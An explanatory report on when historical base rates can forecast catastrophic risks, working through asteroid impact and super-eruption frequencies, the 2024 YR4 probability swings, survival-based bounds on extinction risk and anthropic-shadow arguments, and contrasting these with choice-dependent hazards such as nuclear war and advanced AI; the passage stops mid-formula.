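# When natural-hazard base rates mislead for risks that depend on human choices

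## What is a base rate, and which hazards depend on human choices?

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a chosen set of past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate of the event's probability. Scientists who study natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions, rely heavily on base rates because these events are rare and nobody decides when they happen. The probability of some other large hazards depends partly on human decisions. These include nuclear war, pandemics from engineered pathogens, and disasters involving advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

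We can try to estimate the probability that a large asteroid hits Earth this century, or the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in the same period. Both estimates are single numbers, but a count of past cases helps far more with the asteroid estimate than with the AI one.

The risk of an asteroid impact can be estimated mostly by counting. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that asteroids more than 140 metres across, which can devastate a region, hit Earth about 9 times every 100,000 years. Nobody has watched such an impact, so astronomers count asteroids and calculate from their orbits how often one should hit Earth. The results have been fairly steady. Nugent and colleagues compared eight estimates, from one made in 1941 to their own, and seven lie between 1 and 10 impacts per 100,000 years.

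No AI disaster on the scale in question has happened, so the count is zero. That zero covers only the few years in which anything like the relevant systems has existed, so it is much less informative than a zero over ten thousand years would be. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay addressed to policymakers, goes further and argues that human extinction caused by AI has no usable set of past cases. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as comparisons, but according to the essay, none of these bears on whether anyone will build an AI system far more capable than humans, or lose control of it. The argument is strongest for extinction. Smaller AI disasters may have closer precedents, such as industrial accidents, though how close is open to dispute.

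### Reference classes

A base rate's reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. An insurer estimating a driver's chance of crashing might start with all drivers in the same city, then narrow the class to drivers of the same age, or to owners of the same type of car. Each class has its own crash frequency, and the driver belongs to all of them. Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them, and there is no general rule for where to stop.

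The choice of past data hardly matters for a coin toss. For car accidents, by the essay's rough illustration, it might shift an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom the essay quotes, used the example of a Greek exit from the euro. No country had left the eurozone as of 2015, so the event looked unique. But it could also count as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion, and these classes may have different frequencies. Tetlock thinks such classes are useful even for events that seem to happen without warning, like the collapse of the Soviet Union.

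A reference class gives a more useful base rate the more closely the process behind its past cases resembles the process behind the event in question.

### From a rate to a probability

We use a hazard rate to turn a frequency such as "9 in 100,000 years" into a probability for this century. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Electropedia, an online dictionary of engineering terms, formally defines it as the probability of a failure in a short interval after time *t*, given no failure up to *t*, divided by the length of the interval, as the interval shrinks towards zero.

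The "not yet" in the definition means that the hazard rate at age 95 covers only people who have lived that long. That rate is high, even though few newborns will die in the year after their 95th birthday, since most will die earlier.

A process is stationary if its hazard rate stays the same over the period considered. *Exponential*, a page from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the clicks of a Geiger counter and the arrival of cosmic-ray particles as natural examples. Human mortality is non-stationary because its hazard rate changes over a lifetime.

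With a constant hazard rate the arithmetic is short. Write *r* for the rate and *t* for the length of time, and cut *t* into *n* equal slices. If the slices are thin enough, the chance of an event in any one of them is about *rt/n*, so the chance of getting through that slice safely is 1 − *rt/n*. Getting through all *n* slices has a chance of (1 − *rt/n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*rt*) as the slices get thinner. The chance of at least one event is whatever is left over:

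**P(at least one event in time *t*) = 1 − exp(−*rt*)**

The average wait for an event is 1/*r*. NIST notes that this exponential model is the only one with a constant hazard rate, so anyone who uses the formula assumes stationarity, even if they don't say so.

Suppose an event happens on average once per 10,000 years. Then *r* is 0.0001 per year, and for a century *rt* is 0.01. The formula gives 1 − exp(−0.01), or 0.00995, which is about 1%. Dividing the period by the average interval gives nearly the same answer when the period is much shorter than the interval. Over 10,000 years, though, division gives 100%, while the formula gives 63%. A constant rate doesn't depend on how long it has been since the last event, so the event never becomes "due". After 9,000 years without one, the chance for the next century is still about 1%.

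Nugent and colleagues' estimate for impacts by asteroids over 140 metres is close to this example, at about 0.9% per century. Larger impacts are much rarer. *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report, Chapter 3* (2022) estimates that objects a kilometre across, the threshold for global damage, hit Earth about once every million years, or a 1 in 10,000 chance per century. Physics Today's *The threat from cosmic flotsam* puts the probability of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in a hundred million per year, or one in a million per century.

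All of these are starting estimates, and better information can displace them. By August 2025, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre and expected to find about 50 more. No asteroid discovered so far has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth, as Nugent and colleagues point out. If the missing 50 are on orbits broadly like the rest, the chance of a kilometre-sized asteroid impact this century is roughly a twentieth of what the long-run frequency suggests. (Comets are a separate matter, and astronomers know less about them.)

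### What carries a past frequency into the future

A past frequency is a forecast only if three things hold:

1. The process that produced the past events will also produce the future ones.
2. The hazard rate stays constant.
3. The events do not respond to the estimate.

Asteroid impacts largely meet all three criteria. Collisions in the asteroid belt keep producing fragments, some of which drift slowly into orbits where the planets' gravity can send them towards Earth. This happens over such long timescales that a century is negligible, so neither the process nor its rate is likely to change much before 2100. Publishing an estimate of the impact frequency also has no effect on the asteroids.

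The first two assumptions are separate, because a process can stay recognisably the same while its rate rises. To handle a changing rate, NIST describes dividing the time into short periods, each with its own constant rate. The *rt* in the formula then becomes the sum of each period's rate multiplied by its length. Suppose the one-in-10,000-years hazard keeps its old rate for fifty years and then becomes ten times as likely for the next fifty. The sum is 0.005 plus 0.05, and the chance for the century is about 5.4%. Someone who had only the long quiet record would still forecast 1%, even with correct arithmetic.

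The third assumption fails when a forecast is reflexive, meaning that it changes the behaviour it describes and therefore the probability of the event. For instance, a credible warning of war may lead governments to negotiate or to mobilise.

All three assumptions are in doubt for an AI catastrophe. There is no record of past catastrophes of this kind for future ones to resemble. AI systems change from year to year, and the developers and governments whose decisions affect the risk can read the forecasts.

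### Exogenous and choice-dependent hazards

An exogenous hazard has a probability that does not depend on the people exposed to it. The standard example is an asteroid on its natural orbit. The probability of an endogenous, or choice-dependent, hazard depends partly on the decisions of people inside the system at risk. The contrast comes from finance. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) likens exogenous risk to roulette and endogenous risk to poker.

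The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Definition* of a hazard sorts hazards by origin into natural, anthropogenic and socionatural. Anthropogenic hazards come "entirely or predominantly" from "human activities and choices". Socionatural is a mixed category for hazards in which environmental degradation or climate change plays a part. The anthropogenic category leaves out armed conflict, which falls under humanitarian law, and so excludes nuclear war, which any list of hazards that depend on human choices has to include. The exclusion may still be sensible for an agency concerned with floods and factory fires.

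A hazard with a natural origin can still depend on human choices. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 began with an earthquake and a tsunami, but people had chosen where to put the reactors and how high to build the sea wall. Asking which decisions would change the chance that a hazard occurs is more useful than classifying it by origin.

| Hazard | What produces the event | Decisions that change its chance |
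|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Orbits | None, unless someone deflects the asteroid |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Processes inside the Earth | None that people can take at present |
| Natural pandemic | Pathogens that evolve and spread, often from animals | Farming, wildlife trade, land clearance, early containment |
| Reactor accident | Equipment faults, operators' errors, floods and earthquakes | Design, siting, maintenance, how many reactors run |
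| Nuclear war | Leaders' orders, including orders based on false alarms | Arsenals, alert levels, conduct in a crisis |
| Engineered pandemic | Someone makes a pathogen, and it gets out by accident or intent | Whether anyone tries, laboratory security, access to tools |
| Advanced AI | Systems that developers build and put to use | What developers build, how they test it, when they release it, what governments allow |

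The table lists hazards roughly from least to most dependent on human choices, with no sharp dividing line. Natural pandemics are in the upper half, but they don't fit neatly there. Evolution produces the pathogens, but how people live partly determines how often they encounter new ones and how far an outbreak spreads.

Even asteroid risk, which people could not influence for most of history, can now depend partly on human choices. In NASA's DART mission, a spacecraft struck an asteroid's moon about 150 metres across, changing its speed along its orbit by 2.6 millimetres per second and its orbital period by 33 minutes. Nugent and colleagues consider it plausible that a similar mission, given years or decades of warning, could stop an impactor of about that size from reaching Earth. The published impact frequency is therefore, strictly, the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes.

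At the other end of the table, people determine both the rate of a hazard and whether it exists at all. Before someone builds the pathogen or the AI system, there is no exposure to count. Reactors are also a human invention, but hundreds of them have run for decades and left a record of accidents. A hazard can therefore depend heavily on human choices and still have a usable base rate. Car crashes, for example, depend almost entirely on choices, and insurers predict them well enough to stay profitable.

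### The event and the harm

The probabilities so far have all been for events, such as an impact, an eruption or a war, and don't measure how much harm the event does. PreventionWeb's *Hazard* expresses disaster risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Exposure covers the people, buildings and other assets in the danger zone, and vulnerability covers whatever makes them more susceptible to damage. For a strong earthquake under an empty desert, hazard is high but exposure is close to zero.

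People can act on any of these factors. Deflecting an asteroid lowers the chance of an impact, while evacuating the area where it will land reduces deaths without changing that chance. Nobody can prevent a supervolcanic eruption, but governments can store food for the bad harvests that might follow one. PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z* says that disasters "are not natural, they result from human choices", which is a reasonable claim about the harm from an eruption but false of the eruption itself.

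The distinction matters most for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The chance of an existential catastrophe from some event is the chance that the event occurs, multiplied by the chance that it then leads to such a catastrophe. The 0.9% per century for asteroids over 140 metres is only the chance that an impact occurs. An asteroid of up to about 200 metres might hurt no one if it landed somewhere remote, while one close to 200 metres has a small chance of affecting a million people if it hits a crowded region. On the figures above, only about one in several thousand impacts by asteroids over 140 metres would be on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs.

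Even when people have no influence over whether a hazard occurs, the second factor depends on what they did beforehand and what they do afterward. Past counts of impacts or eruptions contain almost no information about those actions. In a nuclear war, both factors depend on human decisions. Leaders determine whether anyone fires the first weapon and how many more follow. The number of survivors also depends on choices that other governments made years earlier about shelters, farming and food reserves.

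## How are the probabilities of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions worked out?

Recorded history includes no impact by a kilometre-wide asteroid and no eruption of the largest kind. Scientists can still estimate how often these events happen, because smaller asteroids and eruptions are common and frequency falls fairly regularly with size. They measure that pattern where data are plentiful and extend it to sizes with few known cases or none.

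### Extending a curve

The method has four steps:

1. Count events in bands of size, and correct for the ones missing from the record. (Astronomers count the asteroids that could hit Earth instead of past impacts.)
2. Fit a curve that relates size to frequency.
3. Extend the curve to larger sizes.
4. Decide how large an event would have to be to cause global damage, and read off the frequency at that size.

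Volcanologists grade eruptions by the mass of material thrown out. An eruption's magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of that mass in kilograms, minus 7, so each step up means ten times as much material. A magnitude 5 eruption throws out a billion tonnes, and a magnitude 8 eruption, the usual threshold for a "super-eruption", throws out a trillion.

Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, estimate that an eruption of at least magnitude 5 happens somewhere in the world every 14 years on average, one of at least magnitude 6 every 110 years, and one of at least magnitude 7 every 1,200 years. These averages are return periods, or 1/*r* in the constant-rate formula.

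The return period grows 7.9-fold from magnitude 5 to 6 and 10.9-fold from 6 to 7, a geometric mean of about 9.3. For magnitude 8, the return period is about 11,000 years if it grows by that mean, 13,000 if it grows by the larger factor again, and about 18,000 if the factor itself keeps growing at the same pace. These three reasonable extrapolations put the chance of a super-eruption this century between 0.55% and 0.9%. Rougier and colleagues estimate a return period of 17,000 years, or about 0.6% per century, using a curve that bends, fitted to data that include the few very large eruptions on record.

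A single step beyond the data causes only a limited error here, but extrapolation can go much further wrong. Astronomers can check how far with asteroids, because they have found nearly all the large ones. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) estimates, in one version of its model, that there are 6.5 million near-Earth objects more than 10 metres across and 30,000 more than 100 metres across. That is a 217-fold drop for a tenfold increase in diameter. If the number fell by the same factor again, there would be about 140 objects more than a kilometre across, but the model has about 780. The extrapolation is too low because numbers fall more steeply with size among small asteroids than among large ones, which nobody could have learned from the small ones alone.

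### From a count of asteroids to an impact rate

Telescopes miss most small asteroids, so catalogues of discoveries undercount them. Nesvorný and colleagues started with more than 15,000 objects that the Catalina Sky Survey, a telescope programme in Arizona, detected between 2013 and 2022. To estimate how many the survey missed, they simulated large numbers of asteroids with different orbits and brightnesses and checked which ones it would have detected. If the survey would have detected only a tenth of some type of asteroid, each real detection of that type represents about ten asteroids.

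They also had to work out size from brightness. A large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small shiny one, so they used infrared measurements of 428 objects to estimate how much sunlight asteroids of various sizes reflect. Their final totals are 830 ± 60 objects wider than a kilometre and 20,000 ± 2,000 wider than 140 metres.

The total for kilometre-sized objects is lower than the 874 that NASA counts as already found, probably because of the conversion from brightness to size. Catalogued brightnesses also change, and revisions removed 49 objects from roughly the kilometre class in the five months to March 2023. Even the count therefore depends partly on a model, though an error of this size hardly matters for the risk.

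The next step is to multiply the number of objects by the chance that any one of them hits Earth. *NEOMOD* (2023), an earlier version of the same model, includes a comparison that uses an average chance of 0.0015 per object per million years. For 830 objects, that gives about 1.2 impacts per million years, or one every 800,000 years. The same comparison includes a similar estimate of one every 750,000 years.

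For objects over 140 metres, the same calculation gives 3 impacts per 100,000 years. That is probably too low, because a small near-Earth object is more likely to hit Earth than a large one, according to *NEOMOD 2* (2023). It estimates a 4.5% chance of an impact by an object of about this size this millennium, which is equivalent to 4.6 per 100,000 years. Nugent and colleagues' figure, quoted earlier, is 9. Recent estimates based on good surveys can therefore differ by a factor of two, which is small compared with the differences for hazards later in this report.

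Scientists can check the model's impact rates for small asteroids against recorded fireballs, because objects more than about 9 metres across explode in the atmosphere often enough to compare. The basic version of *NEOMOD 2* gives one such impact every 29 years, a rate near the low end of what the fireballs suggest. Accounting for large asteroids that break up when they pass close to a planet raises the rate to one every 17 years, which fits the fireball record better.

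*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects figures for the largest objects from older studies. The paper is mainly about which extinction rates humanity's long survival rules out, but it uses impact and eruption frequencies as a check.

| Diameter | Average interval between impacts | Chance per century | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
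| Over about 9 m | 17 to 29 years | 97% or more | *NEOMOD 2* |
| Over 140 m | 11,000 to 22,000 years | 0.45% to 0.9% | Nugent and colleagues; *NEOMOD 2* |
| Over 1 km | 500,000 to 750,000 years | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 7,500 | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues; *NEOMOD* |
| Over 5 km | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |

### Replacing the average with known orbits

Astronomers use an average rate for asteroids they haven't found. Once they have tracked one for long enough, they can calculate where it will be for decades and no longer need the average for it. As noted earlier, tracking has already cut the estimated risk from kilometre-sized asteroids this century to about a twentieth of the long-run figure. Grav (2023) estimates that about 38% of asteroids over 140 metres are known. If none of these will hit this century and the rest have similar orbits, Nugent and colleagues'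 0.9% falls to a little under 0.6%.

The calculated probability of an impact can change a lot early in tracking. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 and soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. First estimates put its width at 40 to 90 metres, enough to devastate a local area. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the probability of an impact rose to 2.3% and then, on 18 February 2025, to 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations lowered it to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after, and 0.004% by the end of the month.

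The estimated probability that an asteroid will hit Earth can rise and then collapse without any change in the asteroid's path. A few weeks of observations leave a wide range of possible paths, and the impact probability is the share of that range in which the asteroid hits. More observations narrow the range. While the range still includes Earth, Earth takes up a growing share of it, so the probability rises. Once the range no longer includes Earth, the probability collapses. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a well-understood pattern. Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres across, followed a similar pattern in 2004. According to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), its impact probability reached almost 3% before astronomers ruled the collision out.

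We can work through the calculation for the Moon, which stayed in the possible path of 2024 YR4 for another year. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the asteroid's expected position in 2032 along a line through the region of the encounter. Before the JWST observations, the best estimate was −269,000 km, with a standard error of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if it crossed the line between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A bell curve with that centre and spread has 4.2% of its probability in that range, almost exactly the 4.3% that NASA had published.

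If the centre stays fixed while the standard error shrinks, the impact probability first rises to 6.3% at a standard error of 11,500 km, then falls to 3.2% at 5,000 km and about 0.001% at 2,000 km. In practice the centre moves too, but usually by an amount consistent with the stated error.

In February 2026, de Wit and colleagues observed the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope. Their new estimate of its position was −280,610 km with a standard error of 720 km, which put the Moon about 28 standard errors away. They expect the asteroid to pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre and found no possible Earth impact in the next 100 years. NASA (2026) says the estimate changed because the measurements were more precise, not because the orbit shifted.

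The answer came early because someone decided to spend time on that telescope. The asteroid was too faint to observe from the ground, so the answer would otherwise have had to wait until 2028. New surveys will find many more small asteroids like this one, and de Wit and colleagues expect follow-up observations to become the bottleneck. If so, there will be more alerts with impact probabilities of a few per cent, and some may last for years.

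### Two estimates for super-eruptions

Volcanologists can't calculate which volcano will produce the next super-eruption, or when, because they have nothing like an asteroid's orbit to work from. They can monitor a volcano for signs of unrest, but their forecasts for the next century depend on the geological record, and two studies of that record seem to disagree greatly.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two recurrence times for eruptions of 1,000 cubic kilometres: 1.1 million years, from a 2004 study by Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, and 17,000 years, from Rougier and colleagues. These imply chances of 0.009% and 0.6% per century, a 65-fold difference.

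The 17,000-year figure matches its source, but the 1.1-million-year figure doesn't seem to. Rougier and colleagues give the 2004 study's rate as between 1.4 and 22 eruptions per million years, or one every 45,000 to 714,000 years. Even dividing 36 million years by 42 eruptions gives only about 860,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at a longer interval. Rougier and colleagues' own 95% range is 5,200 to 48,000 years, so the two studies' ranges barely overlap, but they disagree much less than the table suggests.

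Both studies use the same size threshold, a trillion tonnes of erupted material, so the remaining gap between their estimates must come from the data and the model. The biggest difference is the period covered. Over 36 million years, erosion and later eruptions destroy or bury many deposits, and mountain-building deforms others beyond recognition. Each lost eruption makes the average interval look longer than it was. The eruption rate has probably changed too, since the 36 million years include two stretches when large eruptions were unusually frequent.

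Rougier and colleagues used only the past 100,000 years of records, and a much shorter period for smaller eruptions. They plotted the running total of known eruptions against time. If eruptions happen at a constant rate and people record all of them, the total should climb in a straight line. Where the line bends, records are probably missing. They judged by eye how far back the records were reliable for each size band and discarded earlier eruptions. Below magnitude 7.5, most of the remaining eruptions came from the last 2,000 years.

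For the largest eruptions, this approach leaves very little data. The record has only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5 in 100,000 years, while the curve implies about three times as many. Rougier and colleagues conclude that geologists have yet to identify several more, perhaps as many as eight, though they admit that this seems high. Their short return period therefore depends partly on eruptions for which nobody has yet found evidence.

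That inference is sound only if very large eruptions lie on the same curve as smaller ones. Rougier and colleagues argue that a worldwide curve should be smooth because it blends the behaviour of many different volcanoes. They also concede that smaller eruptions would be the wrong guide if super-eruptions have a fundamentally different cause. *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2010), which Sparks also co-wrote, had found some evidence that they do. Its model worked well up to magnitude 7, but when extended past magnitude 8 it predicted a maximum eruption size far below that of known eruptions. The paper's explanation was that different mechanisms operate above magnitude 7. The 2018 model avoids the contradiction because its maximum, magnitude 9.3, comes from geological evidence and not from the fit, but this doesn't settle whether the mechanisms differ.

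The last 100,000 years are the better reference class for forecasting this century, because conditions were closer to today's and the record is less damaged. A return period in the tens of thousands of years looks more defensible than one in the hundreds of thousands. Anyone who quotes 17,000 years should mention that the paper's range runs from about a third of that figure to about three times it.

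### How large is large enough?

The fourth step, finding the size at which damage becomes global, is the least certain. The usual threshold for asteroids is one kilometre. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that some researchers consider this too low, and cite an estimate that impacts large enough to disrupt photosynthesis significantly happen only about once every 15 million years. Using the higher threshold lowers the estimated frequency by a factor of 20 or more, which is far more than disagreements about the number of asteroids would change it.

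The evidence for eruptions is just as hard to interpret. Toba, in Indonesia, erupted about 74,000 years ago at magnitude 9.1, ejecting more than ten times the mass of the smallest super-eruptions. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out the human population, but archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time. The volcanic events that geologists link to mass extinctions are floods of lava, which are much larger than super-eruptions and occur about 20 to 30 million years apart.

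The people who survived Toba also didn't depend on power grids or on each year's harvest to feed billions. Self (2006) expects the next very large explosive eruption to disrupt essential services for months or perhaps years. An eruption that early humans survived easily could be a global disaster now, so counting past eruptions can't show how large an eruption would have to be to cause one today.

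### Where human choices come in

People can most obviously change the outcome by preparing. Asteroid 2024 YR4 prompted the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue its first threat notice, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). For volcanoes, Rougier and colleagues cite an assessment that a global monitoring system would be worth at least ten times its cost. That assessment used the 2004 eruption rates, so a shorter return period would strengthen the case for monitoring.

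Technology for deflecting asteroids could raise the probability of an impact as well as lower it. A spacecraft that can push a dangerous asteroid away from Earth could, in principle, push a harmless one towards it. Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro made this argument in 1994, and warned against building deflection systems before anyone needs them. Harmless asteroids that pass near Earth greatly outnumber those on a collision course, so someone who wanted to use one as a weapon would have many to choose from.

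The remaining natural risk from kilometre-sized asteroids this century is roughly 1 in 200,000 (a twentieth of 1 in 10,000), and deflection can't remove more risk than that. If the chance of someone using deflection technology to steer such an asteroid into Earth is higher than 1 in 200,000, the technology does more harm than good, at least for asteroids of this size.

There are good reasons to think that the chance of someone misusing asteroid deflection is very low. A kilometre-wide asteroid has about 300 times the mass of the small body that DART nudged, assuming equal density. Aiming one at Earth would probably take years of precise steering that other countries could watch, and states that want to threaten mass destruction already have faster means. But these arguments are about motives and abilities, and nobody can get a probability of 1 in 200,000 for a deliberate act by counting past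 cases. Part of the best-measured natural risk therefore becomes a judgement about human behaviour.

A small impact could also cause a large catastrophe through human error. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the risk researcher Seth Baum for the possibility that a government mistakes an asteroid explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliates. The asteroid could be much less than a kilometre wide. On the *NEOMOD 2* figures, about three to five objects more than 9 metres across have hit Earth since 1945, and none led to war. That is too few to rule out a serious risk, especially as most parts of the world are not on alert for a nuclear strike at any given moment. Astronomers can estimate how often such explosions happen, but the chance that one leads to war depends on the warning systems of nuclear-armed states and on how tense relations are at the time.

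## What does humanity's long survival rule out?

Estimating natural risk one hazard at a time leaves out any hazard that nobody has discovered. Gamma-ray bursts, for example, were unknown until American satellites built to spot Soviet nuclear tests detected flashes from other galaxies. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues account for undiscovered hazards by estimating the total natural risk from how long humans have survived. No natural cause has wiped out *Homo sapiens* in at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if the total risk were high.

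Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper, put the argument in round numbers in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Two hundred thousand years is 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 540 million.

### From survival to a bound

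With a constant extinction rate *r*, the chance of surviving *t* years is exp(−*rt*). We can treat this as a likelihood, which measures how well each possible rate accounts for the survival we observe. A rate near zero has a likelihood of almost 1, and the likelihood falls as the rate rises. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues look for the rate at which it has fallen to some small fraction *L* of its value for a rate near zero:

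**exp(−*rt*) = *L*, so *r* = ln(1/*L*) / *t***

For *L* = 0.1, ln(1/*L*) is 2.3. Dividing by 200,000 years gives 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 per year. At any higher rate, humanity's survival would be less than a tenth as likely as at a rate near zero. For a much stricter standard, *L* = one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8 and the limit is about 1 in 14,000 per year.

The result depends on when the record starts, and there are several reasonable choices.

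| Start of the record | Length | Yearly limit at *L* = 0.1 | Yearly limit at *L* = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

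The limit based on the whole genus is the least secure. Several human species, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, died out during those two million years. A genus survives as long as any one of its species does, which is more likely than the survival of a particular species. The genus's survival therefore constrains the extinction rate of a single species less than the formula implies.

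If the rate varies, the limit applies to its average. At *L* = 0.1, the yearly rates can total at most 2.3 over the whole record, but the calculation doesn't restrict when the dangerous years occurred.

### Why this is not an estimate

The likelihood falls as the extinction rate *r* rises, so the rate that best fits a record of pure survival is always zero, however short the record is. Hardly anyone thinks the natural risk is exactly zero, but survival is weak evidence for distinguishing between low rates. A rate of one in a million per year gives humanity an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years, and a rate a thousand times lower, one in a billion, gives it a 99.98% chance, so both fit the record well.

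The probability that a given rate is the true one also depends on how plausible each rate seemed before we looked at the record, so a likelihood of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10% probability. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a rate of 1 in 87,000 is ten times as probable as a rate near zero. After taking humanity's survival into account, they should think the two equally probable. The philosopher Teruji Thomas makes the general point in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024): someone whose starting beliefs strongly favour high rates could still believe in one afterwards. A rate with a likelihood of one in a million is much harder to keep believing in, because the starting odds would have to favour it by a million to one for it to end up as probable as a rate near zero.

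In the interview, Ord takes 2,000 centuries of survival to show that natural risk is less than about 1 in 2,000 per century. Survival alone doesn't establish that. At exactly 1 in 2,000, humanity would have had a 37% chance of lasting this long, so its survival would not be surprising. The limit at *L* = 0.1 is about 1 in 870 per century. A lower limit requires either the longer record of the genus, which has problems, or separate evidence about particular hazards.

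### Observer selection effects

Only survivors can examine humanity's record, so they will find that humanity has survived so far whether the risk was low or they were lucky. Several researchers have argued that this bias, called an observer selection effect, undermines estimates like the ones above.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) state the objection most starkly in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*. They argue that Earth's survival for about four billion years does not rule out that the typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years, because Earth might have been extremely lucky. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) turned the objection into a general warning about natural hazards. The "shadow" refers to the catastrophes that nobody could find in their own past.

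The simplest model from Ćirković and colleagues has a single possible eruption, which happens with probability *P* and which humans survive with probability *Q*. Take *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. An eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on only 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets with no eruption gives 550 where people can study the record. Only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past, but the true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier. For events certain to kill everyone, the researchers conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

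The objection applies only to some of the evidence about natural hazards. According to Ćirković and colleagues, it affects hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, whose risk is fairly uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Estimates of how often super-eruptions occur rely on such traces, but asteroid counts don't, because large asteroids that haven't hit Earth are visible whatever happened to Earth in the past. The survival bound seems especially vulnerable to the objection because survival is the only evidence it uses.

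### How much could selection distort the bound?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated this problem. They assume that some time after *Homo sapiens* appeared, people had to become "observers", able to collect and analyse data about their own past. They then recalculate the likelihoods using only histories in which observers appear before extinction. The result depends on how observers arise, so they try four models:

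- **Constant rate:** observers arise through one chance event, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible, which is equally likely at any time.
- **Increasing rate:** one chance event is enough, but it becomes more likely over time, perhaps because populations grow.
- **Multiple steps:** several chance events have to happen in sequence.
- **Fixed time:** observers appear after a set number of years, with no element of chance.

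The constant-rate model's limits change surprisingly little even when observers are extremely slow to arise. The likelihood of a rate *r* becomes (1 + *rt*)exp(−*rt*), and the exponential soon outweighs the factor 1 + *rt* as *rt* grows. The limit at *L* = 0.1 loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000 per year, and the stricter limit from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

People who find 200,000 years behind them are unlikely to be lucky survivors of a very high extinction rate, because such a rate leaves little time for observers to appear. Suppose species like ours typically die out within 1,000 years but would take a million years on average to become observers. Nearly all would die out first. The few that succeeded would take only about 1,000 years on average, so their observers would look back on a short past. If becoming observers took two steps instead of one, the average would still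 be only about 2,000 years.

This argument fails if observers need a fixed waiting time to appear, because early observers are then impossible. If the waiting time is *τ* years, the likelihood becomes exp(−*r*(*t* − *τ*)), and only the years after *τ* count as evidence. With *τ* equal to the full 200,000 years, the record contains no information about the extinction rate. The increasing-rate and multiple-step models approach the same result when they make early observers almost impossible. The multiple-step model needs about 16 steps to make a 200,000-year record typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, and observers then have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing within 10,000 years.

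Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that degree of certainty implausible. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 per year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 485 million by the formula (the paper gives 1 in 200 million, but the argument works either way). Anyone who accepts that humanity survived by that much luck has little reason to insist that observers could not also have appeared early by luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, while similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This shows that cultural change doesn't follow a fixed timetable, but art is very different from fossil dating, so the example is weaker evidence about how early science could have arisen.

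### Is the anthropic shadow real?

Thomas argues that no correction was needed. Suppose Jack lives on Earth, where an eruption could kill everyone, and Jill lives on Mars, where eruptions on Earth can't affect her. Both study Earth's history and find the same number of eruptions, none of which killed everyone on Earth. If one had, only Jill would have been alive to see it. But they have the same evidence about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason for them to estimate the risk differently.

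The mathematics supports this. Suppose a record covers *n* periods and contains *k* eruptions, all of which people survived. Its probability is proportional to

***P*ᵏ(1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *Q*ᵏ**

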